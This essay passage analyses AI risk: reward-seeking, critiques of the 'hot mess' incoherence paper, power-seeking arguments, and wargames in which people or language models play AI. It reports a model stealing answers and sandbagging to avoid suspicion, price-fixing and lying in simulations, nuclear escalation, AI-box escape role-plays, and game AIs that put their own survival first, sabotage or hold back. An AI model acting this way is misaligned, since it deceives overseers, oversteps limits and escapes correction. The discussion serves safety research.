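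Researchers may be able to predict some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, although the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also included how much the reward favoured each behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a general way to measure such pressures.

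Reward-seeking resembles some human behaviour. Students, for example, often write what they think the examiner wants to read. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A human cheat might well do the same, but someone who knew the model only as a courteous assistant wouldn't have expected it. Models can also think about graders without writing those thoughts down. Repeating the promise test on finished models from several companies would show whether safety training removes the motive or only teaches models which promises a grader checks.

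### Whether a strong AI would pursue a single goal

The logical robot usually has one objective and does whatever achieves it. Amodei thinks this picture has misled people who predict disaster. In his January 2026 essay, he objected that they tacitly assume an AI will have a single, narrow goal and a clean plan, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. He still thinks AI could become dangerous, but in messier ways.

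Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They divided each model's errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In the usual formula,

average squared error = bias² + variance,

and incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

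incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Researchers found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer and took more actions. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the researchers concluded that reward hacking deserves relatively more worry than coherent scheming.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this technical "incoherence" isn't what people normally mean by the word. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04. Its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 20%. A better model has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009, so its incoherence is 90%, yet its total error is only a twentieth as large. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 90% that the better model is too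 muddled to carry out a plan.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't show why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. Models may reason longer about questions they find hard. Even incoherence in the everyday sense doesn't make something weak. A commenter in *Anthropic’s hot mess paper overstates its case* suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is obviously much more capable.

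The older argument for single-mindedness doesn't depend on an AI system's personality or inner workings. Money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so a system that is good enough at finding plans will tend to find ones that secure them. Defenders say the tendency comes from which plans work, and that the same pressure is visible in markets and evolution. They expect a system without any such tendency to be too weak for the most ambitious jobs, or to lose to a stronger system that has it.

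The best reply is that training determines which plans a system considers. A programming agent might know that controlling the world's computers would help it finish its program, and still spend all its effort on the code. Most human experts also work largely from trained habits, without calculating the consequences of everything they could do. I find this convincing for a limited job such as fixing a program, but less so for one like running a company against ruthless competitors, where habits of restraint cost money. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations in a simulation where it had to maximise a business's profits.

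Complexity of character is therefore some reason to doubt that an AI would follow a single lifelong plan, but it offers little protection against a ruthless plan for the task at hand. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes it as unproven that models can make undermining human control an enduring goal instead of a strategy for particular situations. Researchers could test this by giving agents months of varied simulated work, with occasional chances to gain extra access that would help only with a later, unrelated job. An agent that took the access only when its current task required it would support Amodei's view. If agents kept collecting access as their tasks and instructions changed, the older argument would look much stronger.

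### Trusting warmth and watching for coldness

A defender who expects a cold machine will watch for the wrong signs. Flat speech and indifference to feelings are easy to notice and train away. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits, though the company admits that shaping character is still more of an art than a science. A developer who removed every trace of coldness might therefore have changed only the model's manner.

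Training a model to deny having emotions could backfire. Marks and colleagues warn that the model may learn to play someone who has emotions and hides them. The same reasoning applies to penalising every sign of frustration.

Expecting an AI to be literal-minded leads people to make a different mistake, putting too much effort into wording instructions and too little into checking what the system does. Careful wording helps when an AI misunderstands its instructions, but not when it understands them and prefers a high score, like the late version of o3.

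The more tempting mistake now is probably to trust an AI because it seems warm, since most people have experienced AI as polite. Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. GPT-4o was a consumer product, and the stakes were low enough for OpenAI to give in. If it had been dangerous, the company would have had to switch off something that many of its customers regarded as a friend.

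An experiment could test how useful an AI's manner is as a warning sign. Researchers could train copies of one model to be affectionate, businesslike or icy, teach some copies of each kind to cheat when they think nobody is checking, and ask experienced users to identify the cheating copies based on ordinary conversations. If the users mostly accused the icy copies, safety teams would know to ignore tone and look at what systems do when they believe nobody is checking.

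## Whether people can play a superintelligence in a wargame

In a wargame, people play the leaders on each side of an invented crisis and decide what to do as it unfolds. A tabletop exercise is a shorter version that a facilitator can run in a few hours. Officials and researchers now use both to prepare for advanced AI, and the organisers have to decide who plays the AI. A person playing the AI will make human plans at a human pace, probably for human reasons.

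In a 1987 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that ordinary analysis could in principle produce most of what a game produces. He thought games were still worthwhile because a person, however rigorous or imaginative, can't "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", and an opponent in a game can do one of those things. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the main passage.

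Schelling meant this as an argument for playing games, and it is a good one when people play people, because a move that would never occur to one player may be obvious to their opponent. In a game about superintelligence, a dozen players can also think of more than one novelist can, which helps with Vinge's problem of writing a character smarter than the author. But every move still has to occur to one of the players, so they can't make a move that no human would think of.

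The pace of play is also unrealistic. In one exercise described below, a half-hour round represents a few months, and the person playing the AI gets the same half-hour as the person playing the President. If the round represents three months and the AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, the AI should have the equivalent of about 25 years to think while the President has three months.

### Exercises in which nobody plays the AI

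The simplest solution is to have people play only people. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and its AI research without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep some of its choices secret afterwards.

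AI appears in the game as a chart of technologies that the teams unlock. When a team deploys the most advanced kind, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. An unsafe system never makes a move, and the facilitator just tells the players how badly things ended.

Players stole one another's AI secrets in nearly every game. The companies usually raced, and the side falling behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or work together, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. No team ever delayed its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. Games often went better when the teams had agreed to pause before reaching that point.

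Some of these results come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually lagged behind. The players' failure to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed them to. But a bad dice roll does players no real harm, and a player with one turn left and a chance to win has little reason to wait.

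Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also left small companies out of its main story, although start-ups led much of the real-world progress. According to the journal version, Gruetzemacher (2025), the players tended to be young, well-educated, affluent and from Europe or North America.

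The facilitators also noticed that people play unfamiliar roles badly. Most players were more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones, and it wasn't clear that the confident performances were accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. If people can't reliably portray a politician from the other party, whom they have watched on television for years, it's hard to see why they would portray a superintelligence any better.

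Rules can sometimes correct for what players find hard to imagine. In 2019 and 2020, the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to challenge the players' assumptions. By 2024, the game's speed had proved closer to reality than their own estimates.

RAND, an American research institute, also has no one play the AI in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven reports that RAND had run 52 of these two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Participants usually act as senior members of the US government and advise the President on a crisis. Girven says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

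*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which many of the players were current or former officials. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

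The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a much faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised.

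In all four sessions, the players doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of the machines at risk, so they wanted ways to switch off only the most dangerous ones. But they didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that made and ran them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. They also wanted someone to analyse the AI's psychology, but the scenario included almost no information about it.

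Most of these findings hold no matter how intelligent the AI is. A government that can't tell who attacked it has a serious problem even if the attacker is not very intelligent. The scenario has also seemed less far-fetched since July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another AI company.

But a scripted AI can't respond to what the players do. The agents had spread by the second turn whatever the players advised in the first, so the exercise couldn't show whether isolating the data centres would have stopped them. Many players thought the agents had spread too far for any effective response. The script assumed this, so citing it as a result would be a mistake.

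### A person in the AI's seat

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, lets a person play the AI in its wargame. Steven Adler (2025), in *Clear-Eyed AI*, described playing the AI in a game with about a dozen players. Other players took the roles of the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The character became more capable each round, including at training even stronger AI, but Adler didn't. He admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would have been.

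The dice are a sensible precaution, because a player who could choose the AI's values might always choose a villain. They also keep the other players unsure of those values. However, the dice can only select from values that the designers thought of, and the player still has to fill in the rest of the character. Similarly, the AI's growing abilities make its player's plans easier to carry out but don't improve the plans themselves. A club chess player who gets an extra piece every few moves may end up with an overwhelming position, but will still choose moves at a club player's level.

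Even so, the players have surprised one another. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they more or less refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control those successors. In another, an American AI wouldn't help improve AI further until the companies put people it trusted in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. In a third, an AI had good values, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western players tried to bring out its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately holding back, and they assumed it was hostile. The AI's player said afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

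The refusal to build successors is the most useful of these stories, because people can assess the argument without trusting the player who thought of it. An AI that wants something has a reason not to hand power to a successor that may want something else. There are good objections to this argument. The AI might expect a rival company's AI to build a successor anyway. Companies might favour AIs that believe their successors are safe, since those AIs would be more useful for research. An AI only slightly smarter than people might also find a way to control its successor, and then it would have no reason to refuse.

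So the game added a possibility that threat models should consider, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that possibility is. If AI players refused in one game out of ten, we couldn't conclude that the real chance is 10%. The secretly friendly AI probably reflects the player more than it reflects how a real AI would behave. Keeping everyone in suspense is fun in a game, but a real AI that wanted a smooth transition might have tried to reassure people.

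One participant has compared two games. In the first, a competent and very worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, the other players behaved as people expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The participant's explanation is mainly about bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. In the first game, China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would probably lose the race. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, China wanted the pause but had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

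That explanation would make sense whoever played the AI, so it is more credible than a claim about an AI's strategy. But the organisers ran each version only once. One of the people involved thought China could have played more boldly, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. To show that the choice of country decided the outcome, the organisers would have to replay both versions several times, with the same player and the same values for the AI.

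The AIs' easy victory in the second game also depended on how persuasive the players allowed them to be. Past a certain level of ability, every important person had to have an AI adviser, and the AIs used disputes between people to get what they wanted. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. In experiments so far, people have often followed advice they asked for, at least when choosing a book, but no experiment has shown anything close to control over a government.

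In the same game, a human player was enough to expose a practical problem with safety testing. The American companies' tests failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. The participant knew of no really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion in real life either.

An early case from RAND shows how much the choice of players can affect a wargame. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both created games in the early 1950s to study how nuclear weapons would affect war and international politics. The mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who saw only one group play might have mistaken its professional habits for a fact about nuclear war. The people who play AI systems in wargames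 today also come from a fairly small circle, and many have read the same scenarios.

Human players can still prove that something is possible. In role-plays that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried, using only text, to persuade another person to let it out. He won the first two games, then one of three played for larger sums of money. His wins show that someone determined to keep the AI locked up can be persuaded to release it, at least in a game where nothing dangerous would really escape. The two losses are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might have succeeded where he failed.

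Defenders learn more from a wargame when the AI player wins. If the AI player beats them with a plan that everyone at the table can follow, a superintelligence could presumably find that plan too, so the defenders have a weakness to fix. If the AI player loses, the defenders learn only that one person couldn't beat them in that game.

### Language models as players

An alternative is to let an AI play. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now very old, made choices that broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive.

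In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none of them ever gave in or withdrew. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and in rare cases a model launched a strategic nuclear attack.

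Human players have often been more careful than Payne's models. A participant in early crisis games told the American broadcaster WGBH that they had expected it to be easy to push the players to the brink of nuclear war. The first of these games was supposed to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, but after many games hardly anything had happened there. The comparison is loose because the scenarios and rules differed, and RAND's mathematicians might have had more in common with the models.

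Another language model behaved very differently in a November 2025 exercise at George Mason University in Virginia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced an AI that played Russia. The AI ran on what the report calls ChatGPT 4.0, which was already out of date. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago.

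The AI kept up the pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, armed Russian coast guard ships blocked the way. The AI also protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged video footage and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. Its speed kept the human players under constant pressure. Its responses also divided them. Some wanted to stay firm, while others worried about how that would look to the public.

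Experts on Russia found many of these tactics realistic but thought the AI player was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of anger or wounded pride. One expert compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken, which the AI hardly played. Its plans also ran without the delays, corruption and false reports that hamper real Russian operations. It made factual mistakes too, such as offering Poland good terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

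This caution may come from the instructions rather than from machines being cold and logical. The instructions penalised escalation, which Wolfe names as one likely cause of the caution, and they didn't describe Vladimir Putin's temperament. Payne's newer models, in a different game, were far from cautious. As in human games, the results depend a lot on how the organisers set up the role.

The experts could compare the AI's portrayal of Russia with decades of real Russian behaviour, but no one can check a portrayal of a superintelligence this way. If a language model played one and made a bizarre move, nobody could tell whether it was a blunder or something a greater mind would do. The model might also base its portrayal on fiction, since Marks and colleagues found that language models can draw on stories about villainous AIs. The human-genius picture would then shape the game even though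 no human was playing the AI.

### Making the AI player less human

Organisers can partly compensate for each of the human player's limits. Time is the easiest to fix. They could give the AI's side the scenario in advance, or pause the game between rounds while it plans. Five people spending three eight-hour days on a move would put in 120 hours of thought, 240 times the President's half-hour. They would catch many careless mistakes, but their plan would still be only a very well-prepared human one.

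The five people could also have different skills, since no single player knows as many fields as well as an AI does. The organisers could represent separate copies of an AI, or rival AIs, by putting the helpers in different rooms and letting them exchange only short notes.

The rules of a wargame can give the AI's player some abilities that no person has. For example, the player could read the other teams' private messages, or take back a move after seeing the response. A mediocre chess player who can take back moves is much harder to beat, and an ordinary person who can do the same in a wargame might seem to have remarkable foresight. The facilitator could also let the AI succeed at something without asking the player to explain how.

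However, such rules can decide the game. If the AI's hacking always succeeds, its victory shows only that the designers made it powerful. The organisers could play the same scenario at several levels, starting with an AI that can do only what existing systems can do and adding one power at a time. They would then learn how powerful the AI must be to break each defence. Any defence that fails against a weak AI needs fixing, whatever superintelligence turns out to be like. Surviving every level would not prove a defence safe, because a superintelligence might have powers that nobody thought to include.

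An AI partner might help with Schelling's problem more directly. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, held in April 2025. Each of the six players had an AI assistant. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This probably means three people out of four, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number.

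That is very little evidence, but it is the right thing to measure. A better test would have the players write down every option they could think of before consulting the assistant. Experts who didn't know where each idea came from could then judge which of the assistant's additions would have worked. The assistant's answers would also have to be short, because Brennan and colleagues noticed that long ones overwhelmed or discouraged some players.

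If an AI plays the superintelligence alone, Wolfe's suggestions for simulating Russia better are partly useful. The facilitator should know the AI's objective from the start, and the AI should record the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. This would make it easier to tell a plan from a series of plausible moves, though the AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Wolfe also recommends adding pride, misunderstandings and bureaucratic confusion, which make sense for Russia but would make a superintelligence more like a human government.

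Organisers could also test how well people play AI systems that already exist. They could ask experienced players to act as a current model in a simulated crisis, then run the same crisis with the model itself in that role. If the players foresaw most of what the model did, their portrayal of a somewhat stronger system would deserve some trust. If the model kept doing things that none of them had thought of, there would be little reason to believe their portrayal of a superintelligence.
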